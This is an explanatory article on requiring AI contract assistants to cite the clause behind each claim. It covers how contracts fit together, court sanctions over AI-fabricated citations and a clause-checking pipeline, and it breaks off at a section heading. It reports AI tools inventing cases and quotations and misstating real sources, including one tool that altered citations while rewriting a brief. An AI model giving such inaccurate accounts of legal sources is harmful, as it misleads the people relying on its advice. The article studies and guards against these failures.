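# Should AI Contract Advice Have to Cite the Clause Behind Each Claim?

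## What does it mean to tie contract advice to a clause?

AI assistants now explain leases, subscriptions and commercial contracts to lawyers and the public. Their answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong, and a tenant or subscriber usually has no quick way to tell which. One proposed safeguard is to require an assistant to attach to every claim the exact contract wording or legal text it is based on. For contracts, the natural unit is the clause, a numbered provision that is the smallest unit the parties normally refer to.

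Courts have already sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had made up. Contract advice can go wrong even when nothing is made up, because an assistant can accurately quote a clause that grants a right and leave out a later clause that takes most of it away. The value of a citation rule therefore depends a good deal on how a contract's clauses affect one another.

### How a contract fits together

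*How to Read a Contract* (Burnham, 2003), a guide for novices, describes the usual parts of a contract in their typical order. The title and the names of the parties come first, sometimes followed by recitals, which give the background to the deal. Definitions come next, then the operative language, which contains each side's promises and the events that must happen before a promise falls due. The boilerplate usually comes near the end and contains ground rules found in almost every contract, such as how the parties may change it, which law applies and where they must bring a dispute. Burnham advises readers to skip the definitions at first and go back to one only when an operative clause uses the term. This is part of what he means by calling contract reading "nonlinear". Someone with a live dispute tends to start at the disputed clause and work outwards.

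Exceptions are one reason to read beyond the clause that states a right or obligation. The drafting guide ContractStandards points out that a condition or exception may come before or after the obligation it qualifies. It is easy to find when both are in the same sentence, but often they aren't. In the home broadband terms that BT (2026), a British telecoms company, brought into force in January 2026, the details of a single right are spread across several clauses and other documents. Clause 10g allows a customer to leave without a fee if download speeds regularly fall below a guaranteed minimum, provided the customer has first followed BT's instructions for fixing the problem. The right does not extend to someone who renewed knowing that the line was slow, and further conditions are on a web page. Clause 13a sets out the fee, 13c lists the departures that are exempt from it, and 13d explains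 how it is calculated. The fee applies only during a minimum term, whose length is given not in these clauses but in the order confirmation, the letter or email that BT sends after accepting an order.

When a contract consists of several documents, two of them may conflict. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 4*, part of an intergovernmental institute's model rules for international contracts, ranks all terms equally by default, but specific provisions prevail over general ones, and the parties may set their own ranking, as they often do in complex deals with several documents. Lawyers call a clause that does this a precedence clause. Hall Ellis' *Precedence and Interpretation Clauses*, a law firm guide, says it often sits just below the definitions or in the boilerplate and has a "dramatic effect" on how the rest of the contract reads. BT includes one in a definition, which says that if the tariff guide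 and the order confirmation give different figures for the annual price rise, the figure in the order confirmation applies, so a customer could quote the tariff guide accurately and still have the wrong number.

Contracts also change over time. Burnham describes a bank that agrees by telephone to take a borrower's car payment on the tenth of the month, then repossesses the car on the seventh, relying on boilerplate under which only a signed document can alter the loan. He thinks the borrower may eventually win, after a lot of hassle. Documents that a contract refers to can change too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on contracts that name an AI model to fill their gaps, cites the drafting convention that such a reference means the version that existed at signing, unless the contract provides otherwise. It also cites a decision under New York law that went the other way because the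 parties had known that revisions would come and had used catch-all language. So an assistant that follows the link in BT's clause 10g and quotes today's page might not be quoting the customer's contract.

English law requires courts to read a contract as a whole. In the UK Supreme Court's *Wood v. Capita Insurance Service Limited* (2017), Lord Hodge wrote that interpretation is not "a literalist exercise" that looks only at the wording of one clause. Capita had bought a motor insurer and then learned that the insurer's telephone staff had misled customers. Clause 7.11 of the purchase agreement required the sellers to cover losses from mis-selling that arose out of claims or complaints. There had been no complaint; Capita and the insurer had reported the matter to the regulator themselves. The High Court still held the sellers liable, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court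 unanimously upheld its decision.

According to its press summary, the UK Supreme Court relied partly on the grammar of clause 7.11 and partly on a schedule elsewhere in the agreement. The schedule's warranties also covered mis-selling but gave the buyer, Capita, only two years to claim, a deadline it apparently missed. It made commercial sense for the contract to combine a wide protection that had a time limit with a narrow one that had none. An adviser who read only clause 7.11 would have missed half the argument. However, the High Court had the whole contract to read and still reached the opposite conclusion.

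Finally, some of the law that governs a contract isn't written in it. Contract law supplies default rules for issues the text doesn't address, and regulation can override the text. Burnham gives the example of residential leases, where eviction rules in most American jurisdictions bind the landlord regardless of the lease's terms.

### How a model answers from a document

A language model produces text from patterns learned in training and from whatever text is in its input. If it has never received a particular lease, it can only answer from what leases are generally like. So that the model can answer about that lease, software places the lease in the input along with the question. If the material is too long, the software first searches it for passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Documents at first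 had to be split into chunks because early models could take in so little text. GPT-2's limit was about 750 to 800 English words at once, according to the University of Basel lecture *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025). Current models can take in an entire consumer contract, but RAG is still used for large collections.

RAG can miss relevant contract clauses because it searches for text that resembles the question. A search for "slow broadband" will readily find a clause about slow broadband, but it may miss a precedence clause, which shares hardly any words with the question. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the limits of RAG in law, reports that earlier legal AI systems fabricated whole citations, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents in ways that are out of date or structurally incomplete. In a contract, that could mean citing a superseded version,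 or a right without its exception.

### Claims, quotes and support

A claim is one checkable statement in an assistant's answer. The sentence "You can cancel, but you must give 30 days' notice" contains two. A consequential claim is one that could change what the user does, such as a claim about a deadline, a right, a duty or a sum. Clause-level provenance is a recorded link from each claim to the exact clause, or words within it, on which the claim rests. (Contract software also uses the phrase for the drafting history of a clause, such as its source library, version and approver in IntelAgree's *Clause-level provenance*, which is not the sense used here.)

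Two further terms, verbatim quote and support, are easy to confuse. A verbatim quote matches the words of the cited source exactly, apart from differences of formatting. Support is the relation in which the cited text establishes the claim, and it may be full, partial or absent. Suppose a contract provides that "the customer may end this agreement on 30 days' notice". Those words fully support the claim that 30 days' notice is enough to end the agreement. They only partly support "you can leave on 30 days' notice and pay nothing", because they don't cover the cost of leaving, and they don't support a claim about refunds at all. The quote is verbatim in all three cases. Judging support is harder than matching words, especially in contracts. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) recounts that ContractNLI, a test in which software must judge statements against a contract and find the evidence, attributed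 this difficulty to exceptions and negation.

A citation can also point to a whole document, a clause, or a span of words. If an assistant cites a whole document, the user learns only which contract the answer came from and has to search it for the relevant passage. BT's terms, for example, have more than twenty numbered clauses and rely on several other documents. Citing a clause matches the way parties and judges refer to contracts, and it usually keeps a promise together with the conditions written next to it. A span of words is the fastest to check, but citing one also makes it easiest to leave out something important. An assistant could quote "you can end the agreement without paying a fee for cancelling early" accurately from BT's clause 10g and omit every condition in the clause.

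Existing software does not necessarily cite by clause. In *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, Anthropic promises "valid pointers" to the documents that the user provides. The pointer is a range of pages for a PDF and a range of characters for plain text. Developers can instead divide the document into their own blocks for the model to cite, so someone who wants clause numbers can split the contract by clause beforehand. A valid pointer guarantees that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the claim.

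### An example: leaving a slow broadband contract

The following contract is invented. It has five clauses that matter here:

- **Clause 1.3:** "Guaranteed minimum" means the minimum speed stated in the order confirmation.
- **Clause 4.1:** The customer may end the contract free of charge if the speed falls below the guaranteed minimum.
- **Clause 4.2:** Clause 4.1 applies only if the customer has reported the fault and the provider has left it unrepaired for 30 days.
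- **Clause 9.2:** If the order confirmation and these terms conflict, the order confirmation prevails.
- **Clause 12:** The provider excludes all liability.

A customer uploads the terms and asks, "My broadband is slow. Can I leave for free?"

Nobody can answer yes or no from the terms alone. The customer says "slow", but the contract depends on a number in another document. It is also unclear whether or when the customer reported the fault. The order confirmation might contain its own rule on leaving, such as a 60-day repair period, and under clause 9.2 that rule would override the 30 days in clause 4.2. Clause 12 excludes liability, but that does not obviously affect a right to leave, and the principle that specific provisions prevail over general ones supports this reading. Whether such a sweeping exclusion binds a consumer at all depends on the law on unfair terms.

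The invented clauses closely follow British practice. Under *Better Broadband Speed Information* (2018), a voluntary code from the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, a provider that signs up must let a customer leave without penalty if, after the customer reports a problem, the speed falls below the guaranteed minimum on at least three successive days and the provider fails to fix the problem within 30 days of the report. The code allows extra time in some cases, for instance if the customer cancels an engineer's visit. According to Ofcom's web page *Codes of practice* (2010, last updated in July 2025), BT is among the signatories, and a 2022 revision changed how the right applies to bundles but left the other protections unchanged.

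The minimum can be lower than customers expect. Ofcom requires it to be at least half the advertised speed for cable and full-fibre lines, measured at the router, so weak wifi elsewhere in the home doesn't count. Someone who pays for 100 megabits per second and gets 60 has good reason to call the service slow, but may still have no right under the code to leave.

### Four levels of requirement

A rule that demands "a citation" could be asking for any of four things, each stricter than the last:

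1. The answer shows a source.
2. The quoted words exist in that source.
3. The quoted words support the whole claim.
4. The answer also shows the qualifying clauses, meaning any clause that defines, limits, excepts or overrides the one quoted.

Suppose the assistant tells the broadband customer, "Yes, you can leave for free," and quotes only clause 4.1. The answer meets level 1, which it could have met just by naming the contract. It also meets level 2, because the quoted words are in clause 4.1, and a simple program could confirm this by comparing the quote with the clause.

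The answer fails at level 3 because clause 4.1 only partly supports it. The clause gives a right to customers whose speed is below the guaranteed minimum, and this customer has only mentioned that the service is slow. The assistant can easily fix the answer by writing "You can leave for free if your speed has fallen below the guaranteed minimum". Clause 4.1, taken alone, then establishes the whole claim. But a customer who measures a low speed on Monday and cancels on Tuesday will still get a bill, because of clause 4.2.

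A court would read clause 4.1 together with clause 4.2, so a lawyer might rightly object that clause 4.1 never supported the repaired claim. But a check that compares a claim only with the passage beside it will pass the answer, because it doesn't include clause 4.2. Level 4 is therefore a separate requirement. To meet it, the assistant would have to write something like: "Possibly. You can leave free of charge if your speed is below the minimum in your order confirmation (clauses 4.1 and 1.3), but only once you have reported the fault and the provider has left it unrepaired for 30 days (clause 4.2). Check the order confirmation for different rules, because it overrides these terms (clause 9.2)."

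That answer is longer and less welcome than a yes. It is also harder to verify, because the checker has to read the rest of the contract to know that no other clause qualifies clause 4.1. Deciding what counts as a qualification also takes some judgement. Clause 12 arguably qualifies everything, and an assistant that displayed it without comment could scare a customer out of using a right they have. In this case, the most important qualifying text, the order confirmation, is not in the file the customer uploaded, so the assistant cannot cite it. The assistant has to ask for it or abstain, which means declining to answer the part of the question that the sources do not settle.

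## What have courts punished, and would citation checks have prevented it?

The courts provide the fullest public record of errors in AI-written citations. Most of these citations are to earlier cases, not contract clauses, but court briefs and contract advice both contain claims about someone's legal position that rest on a text the reader could, in principle, look up. People have now checked the citations in many briefs, so these briefs can be used to test the four levels of requirement.

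### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline's motion to dismiss. Their brief relied on at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a lawyer and lecturer in Paris. The invented decisions had plausible names, such as Martinez v. Delta Airlines, and came with their own quotations and citations.

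When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith, largely because of how the lawyers had behaved after the challenge. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

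Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have started quoting that line to lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The words "existing law" come from Rule 11, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. Most of the later American decisions apply this rule or a similar one, and none required a new law about AI.

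### What the database counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded and went through the file. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Many of the 2,334 decisions in Charlotin's database ended in a warning or an order to explain, not a sanction. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, with exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He leaves out mere allegations and false citations unrelated to AI. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as professional sanctions and 158 that listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Nobody knows how many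 AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and he doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered". Late reporting may explain some of the fall, however. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, they leave 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only about 712 in the last days of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then. He will presumably find more from this autumn too.

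The database sorts errors by type. Fabricated authority is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, but false quotations from real cases have their own category. Misrepresented authority is a real source cited for a claim it does not support. A smaller category covers outdated law, such as a decision that a higher court has since overturned. One filing can contain several types of error. In 50 entries that Charlotin dates between 9 and 23 January 2026, 47 contained fabricated authority, 17 misrepresented a real source, 10 had false quotations and 2 relied on overturned cases. In 26 entries, fabrication was the only error recorded.

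Those shares probably reflect what gets caught more than what AI systems get wrong. An invented case is the easiest error to prove, because a search for it finds nothing. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, for example, one of the 26, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief contained any false citations, and the entry lists a single fabricated case. Charlotin's own automated checker, PelAIkan, found at least two, as well as several misrepresentations. The mix of errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

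### Who files them, and with what

People without a lawyer account for most of the entries. Vaquill counted 885 American entries from people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, collects confirmed and suspected incidents in the United Kingdom. People representing themselves made up 64% of its first hundred, and lawyers or their firms 18%. In one High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

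Lawyers still account for a substantial share of entries, and the number involving them has grown quickly. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The most detailed analysis of these lawyers is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, from Stanford. She read the orders in 114 American cases from the database, dated June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than a thousand. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%. These figures are consistent with the problem coming from overworked lawyers with small research budgets, roughly as in Mata, but small firms also make up a large part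 of the American profession, and the analysis doesn't adjust for that.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those and Westlaw's AI products in 6. By October 2026, Vaquill had found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About half of the 117 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would still have allowed those products.

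### Real cases, false law

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved an AI product made for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking and was appealing increases to his sentence. His court-appointed lawyer told a staff member to upload the court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and have it draft the briefs, and he did not check the result properly, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The briefs misdescribed the holdings of real decisions and included quotations that appear in no legal authority. The court examined the lawyer's conduct under Model Rule 5.3, which covers lawyers' supervision of non-lawyer staff. It removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Farris got a new lawyer, and the briefing had to start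 again.

A Delaware case from the same year is more instructive, because the lawyer corrected his brief but left false statements in it. In January 2026 the defendants in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees told the Court of Chancery that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the text and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, found that he had removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for the idea that fiduciaries nearly always have financial interests aligned with the companies they serve. Perconti is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain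 that idea.

The lawyer had insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have raised the errors with him before telling the judge. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" about false citations. She wrote that under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, let alone an AI program. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of Perplexity, an AI search tool. The firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, apologised in July and asked the court not to impose sanctions. In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

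Lawyers had made the same kind of correction a few months earlier in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon federal case. They deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that had depended on them. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup. The October database lists $110,204.38 for the case, the largest sum it records against an American lawyer. Such totals can include the other side's legal fees.

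Courts tend to punish lawyers for how they respond when challenged, as well as for the original error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit found in Fletcher v. Experian that a lawyer had used AI to write "a substantial portion, if not all" of a reply brief (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief*, 2026). The brief had 21 errors. She first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to improve her prose, according to Legal Newsline. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more candid. In June 2026, in Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said that an early admission might have helped them.

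Judges differ over how far responsibility extends among lawyers who sign the same filing. In Lexos v. Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) held that all five of one party's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the other four according to their roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Some courts do very little. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a lawyer's brief was full of erroneous and invented citations, and the Seventh Circuit's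 majority reminded the lawyer to take care, over a dissent favouring sanctions.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

Level 1, showing a source, would have stopped almost none of this. The false statements in these briefs came with citations, which made them look like law. When challenged, the lawyers in Mata even filed purported copies of the opinions. Requiring sources does little if the system that wrote the claim can also write the source, so whoever checks the claim has to get the text from somewhere else.

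The other levels divide the errors more usefully. The counts in the last column come from the same 50 January entries and total more than 50 because some filings had several kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Lowest level that would catch it | Filings, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case or document | Mata v. Avianca | 2: the quoted words exist | 47 |
| Invented quotation from a real case | United States v. Farris | 2: the quoted words exist | 10 |
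| Real source that does not say what the brief claims | The "corrected" brief in Leiske v. Kidd | 3: the words support the whole claim | 17 |
| Real case that a later decision has overturned | Tolbert v. State, in Georgia | 4: qualifying material is shown too | 2 |

Software can do the level 2 checks. According to Hicks, CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, has a developer tool that checks a brief's citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it cannot find. In 47 of the 50 filings, searching for the cited cases would have revealed at least one problem. In 33 of the 50, looking up each case and comparing each quotation would have caught every kind of error on record. In the other 17, a person or a more capable program would have had to read the source and compare it with the claim. Given what PelAIkan found in Mendez, 17 is probably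 too low.

Even checking that a case exists requires a reliable database. Castel attached one of the invented opinions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, added the full text and linked its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A few days later they replaced the text with an image. In Gharavi v. Google, a 2026 California case, a nonexistent citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law, and the court accepted that the lawyer had made an innocent mistake.

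The check also has to come last. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reports that Lawrence Chang, a Texas lawyer, took real cases from Westlaw and then pasted his draft into a ChatGPT legal tool to improve the writing. By his account, the tool altered some citations and added others. The court struck out his motion. Checking the sources before that final edit would not have caught the changes. An AI assistant could likewise retrieve the right clause and draft an accurate answer, then introduce errors when it rewrites the answer in friendlier language.

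Leiske shows a weakness in any rule that stops at level 2. While the false statements were in quotation marks, a program could have searched the cited opinions for those words and reported them missing. Once the lawyer removed the marks, the program would have had nothing to search for, though the brief was no more accurate. A contract assistant could pass in the same way by paraphrasing a clause and adding its number. A quotation check therefore works only if the rule requires a quotation for each consequential claim, and even then a claim may be wrong although its quotation is accurate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight places in one motion where the authorities did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the unsupported points.

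Lawyers have for decades checked for overturned decisions with citators, which are services that track how later courts have treated a case. The good ones are mostly commercial. Hicks describes a recent test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also conceded points that the client had no need to give up. No citation check would catch that, because a concession can cite a real case accurately. Contract advice can go wrong in a similar way to a brief that cites an overturned case, by relying on a clause that a later clause or another document overrides. But there is no citator for contracts, since nobody publishes a list of which terms in a particular tenant's lease qualify the others.

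### Why mistakes surface in court

When a lawyer files a brief, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for errors and can sometimes get paid for finding them. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found the fake citations, according to Bloomberg Law. The judge may also catch errors that the opponent misses. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge spotted the errors and began drafting an order before seeing what opposing counsel would do.

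Outsiders can also look for errors, because many filings are public. A Houston Chronicle reporter told Marks (2025), in *A legal filing by the Houston Housing Authority*, that the newspaper had found 11 false quotations from real cases in a single filing for the city's housing authority. When a court deals with an error, it usually writes a decision, which is how Charlotin learns of it. Even so, UNC Law Library points out that the record includes only people who were caught and whose court reported the error.

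Private contract advice has hardly any of these safeguards. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant she must give three months' notice when her lease says two. No opponent receives the answer, and nobody signs it. The landlord would know it was wrong, but he never sees it, and even if he did, he would have little reason to object to an extra month's rent. The tenant may simply pay. If the assistant instead gives too short a notice period and she leaves too early, she will learn of the mistake when the landlord demands money. That might lead to a dispute, but probably not to a published judgment that mentions the assistant.

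The scarcity of contract advice in the court record is weak evidence that the advice is good. Contract is the most common area of law among the American lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, with 135 of 587, but those errors were in papers filed during contract lawsuits rather than in contract advice. A few entries involve misread documents. In Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand, a Maryland case, Charlotin lists four misrepresented exhibits or submissions and one fabricated case. Misrepresenting a document is closer to what a contract assistant might get wrong. The assistant works mainly from a file the user supplies, so a program can easily confirm that a quoted clause is there, and the errors it misses will mostly be misreadings and omissions. In court, an opponent would look for those errors, but a tenant who asked the assistant for help because she found her lease hard to read usually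 has to catch them herself.

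## How does software attach a clause to each claim?

A program can check a contract citation only if it can identify where each clause begins and ends. Contracts usually arrive as PDFs or scans, which record where words appear on a page but often not which clause they belong to. The steps below turn that file into a checked answer, combining parts of several systems that researchers and companies have described.

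### The procedure

1. Split the contract into a tree of clauses. The program takes in the file and produces a tree in which, for example, clause 4 is the parent of clauses 4.1 and 4.2. For each clause it stores an identifier, the exact text, the positions of the first and last characters, and a version record. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) does the last of these by giving each clause a start and end date, so that an amendment requires new processing only for the clauses it changes. A scan first has to go through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters and sometimes loses words. Page breaks cut clauses in half, so *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, has a model merge the parts and record the clause's first and last page. Tables are another weak point. Kutiyanawala, Zhou and colleagues,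 in *Systems for Grounding AI Extraction in the Source Document*, describe the system at Ironclad, a contract software company, where the model that splits documents leaves out tables and signature blocks. A cancellation fee that appears only in a table would need separate handling.

2. Resolve definitions and cross-references. The tree goes in, and it comes out with links from each clause to the definitions it uses and the clauses it mentions. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a model list these references, including implicit ones. The software that Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, built at the legal data company Syntheia then fetches every provision that a retrieved clause refers to. But references often run only one way. In the invented broadband contract, clause 4.2 mentions clause 4.1, while clause 4.1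 doesn't mention 4.2. A program that only follows references outwards from the right to leave would never reach the condition on it, so it should store each link in both directions. A precedence clause is harder because it may not mention any clause by number. The program has to recognise it and link it to everything it could override.

3. Retrieve the relevant clauses. The question and the linked tree go in, and a short list of clauses comes out. In one of Syntheia's designs, a model scans an index of headings, snippets and tags such as "has a condition", then picks at most ten clauses. Similarity search is cheaper but cannot tell which version is in force. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a station whose 2020 contract required Grade 25 concrete in clause 4.2. A 2022 amendment changed that to Grade 30, and a 2024 document made it Grade 40. All three passages resemble a question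 about concrete. A single consumer contract rarely needs retrieval, and Hany and colleagues calculate that giving the model the whole text is also cheaper when someone asks repeated questions about one document of about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

4. Generate the answer. The model receives the question and the clauses, and it returns claims with a quotation or pointer for each. Some claims may come back without one. Anthropic tells developers that its interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, and that a prompt demanding only structured data may produce few or none. A sentence can also contain two claims and a citation that covers only one of them. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in an evaluation of search systems, avoids this by extracting single facts of up to 22 words from the evidence. A model then turns each fact into one sentence,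 which may cite only the sources attached to that fact.

5. Match the quotations. The program compares each quotation with the stored text and returns its position in a clause, or a failure. Line breaks and OCR errors can make a genuine quotation fail, and a phrase that occurs in several clauses can match the wrong one.

6. Check support. The claim, the cited words and any linked clauses go in, and a label of full, partial or absent support comes out. This calls for an entailment check, an automated test of whether a passage implies a statement. Cruder tests let errors through. In Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, a sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and at least a tenth of its words appear there, or if a similarity score reaches 0.40. By the word count alone, "You can leave for free" and "You cannot leave for free" would both pass against clause 4.1, because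 each shares the word "free" with it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also separates claims that the sources refute from claims that they simply don't cover. A contract assistant should correct the first kind, but for the second it may need to ask for another document.

7. Release, narrow or withhold each claim. The labelled claims go in, and the answer that the user sees comes out. The program releases a fully supported claim, cuts a partly supported one down to what the clause establishes, and withholds the rest. Barua and colleagues apply a simpler version to whole answers. If an answer fails, the model gets one more attempt with feedback from the check, and a second failure produces a standard refusal. Deciding claim by claim preserves more of the answer, but it creates a new way to mislead. If the citation for a condition fails, the program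 might withhold the condition and still release the right it limits. It should release or withhold the two together.

### When does a quotation match?

In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 1,915 legal questions from Canadian federal statutes and used a program to check its quotations. They found that the model writing the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text in between. Lawyers quote lists this way too. A plain search for the whole string would have flagged these quotations as fabricated, so the researchers sorted matches into six tiers.

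Suppose a lease says, "The tenant may end this lease early if: (a) the landlord sells the property; or (b) the heating fails for more than 14 days."

| Tier | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character matches | "the heating fails for more than 14 days" |
| Normalised | The text matches once the program ignores spacing and emphasis | The same words with an extra line break |
| Cleaned | The program also ignores quotation marks, section notes and closing punctuation | The same words ending in a comma |
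| Assembled | Separate fragments each match | "The tenant may end this lease early if the heating fails for more than 14 days" |
| Partial | At least half the fragments match | "The tenant may end this lease early if the boiler breaks" |
| Unsupported | None of these tests succeeds | "The tenant may leave whenever she likes" |

Xu and colleagues discarded questions whose quotations fell in the last two tiers. The assembled tier carries the most risk for contracts. If a lease read "The tenant may end this lease early, but only after the first year, if the heating fails", someone could join the first and last parts and drop the condition, and every fragment would still match the lease. A stricter program could use the clause tree to allow a join only between a list's opening words and one of its items, and could mark the gap for the reader.

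Some systems repair an inaccurate quotation instead of rejecting it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, noticed that models often got a few words of a quotation wrong, so their software looks for the most similar passage in the cited document. It requires an overlap of at least 0.7, measured as the number of distinct words the two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. If a model misquotes "end the lease by giving 30 days' notice in writing" as 60 days, the two versions share 9 of 11 words, an overlap of 0.82. The software would restore the correct quotation, but the claim next to it might still be based on 60 days, so the check that the quotation supports the claim has to come after the repair.

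### What if the clause is out of date?

A quotation can match its source exactly and support the claim, yet come from a version that no longer applies. The version record is supposed to prevent this, but it may have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether AI models catch such outdated citations, using 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave the models an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement, and asked them to find any errors.

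With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of those 24 from the documents alone, but only 9 when it also had the faulty record. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 23 to 1. Changing the record's wording to "no replacement recorded" didn't help. When warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the four models regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms returned too.

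These were whole documents, and contract amendments often change a single clause, which is probably harder to spot. The result still matters for an assistant working from a customer's upload, because the assistant has only the versions it received. Its record will often have gaps, so it should not treat the absence of an amendment as proof that the clause is current.

### The broadband question again

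The customer with slow broadband uploads the terms and asks whether she can leave for free. The program splits the file and links clause 4.1, the right to leave, to the definition in clause 1.3 and the condition in clause 4.2. It also finds that clauses 1.3 and 9.2 refer to an order confirmation that isn't in the file, and records it as missing. The contract is short, so the model receives all of it and drafts three claims, each with a quotation.

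| Draft claim | Clause quoted | Quotation matches? | Support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can leave for free | 4.1 | Yes | Partial | Narrow it to speeds below the guaranteed minimum |
| You must have reported the fault and given the provider 30 days to repair it | 4.2 | Yes | Full | Release it with the first claim |
| Your guaranteed minimum is 50 megabits per second | 1.3 | Yes | Absent | Withhold it and ask for the order confirmation |

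The third claim is a plausible guess, although the quotation beside it is real. Clause 1.3 only identifies where the customer can find the figure. The program has also marked clause 9.2 as a precedence clause, so it adds a warning that the order confirmation could change the 30 days.

If the program had stored references in one direction and retrieved only clause 4.1 with its definition, it would have released the narrowed first claim without the repair condition.

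### Cite while writing, quote first, or search afterwards?

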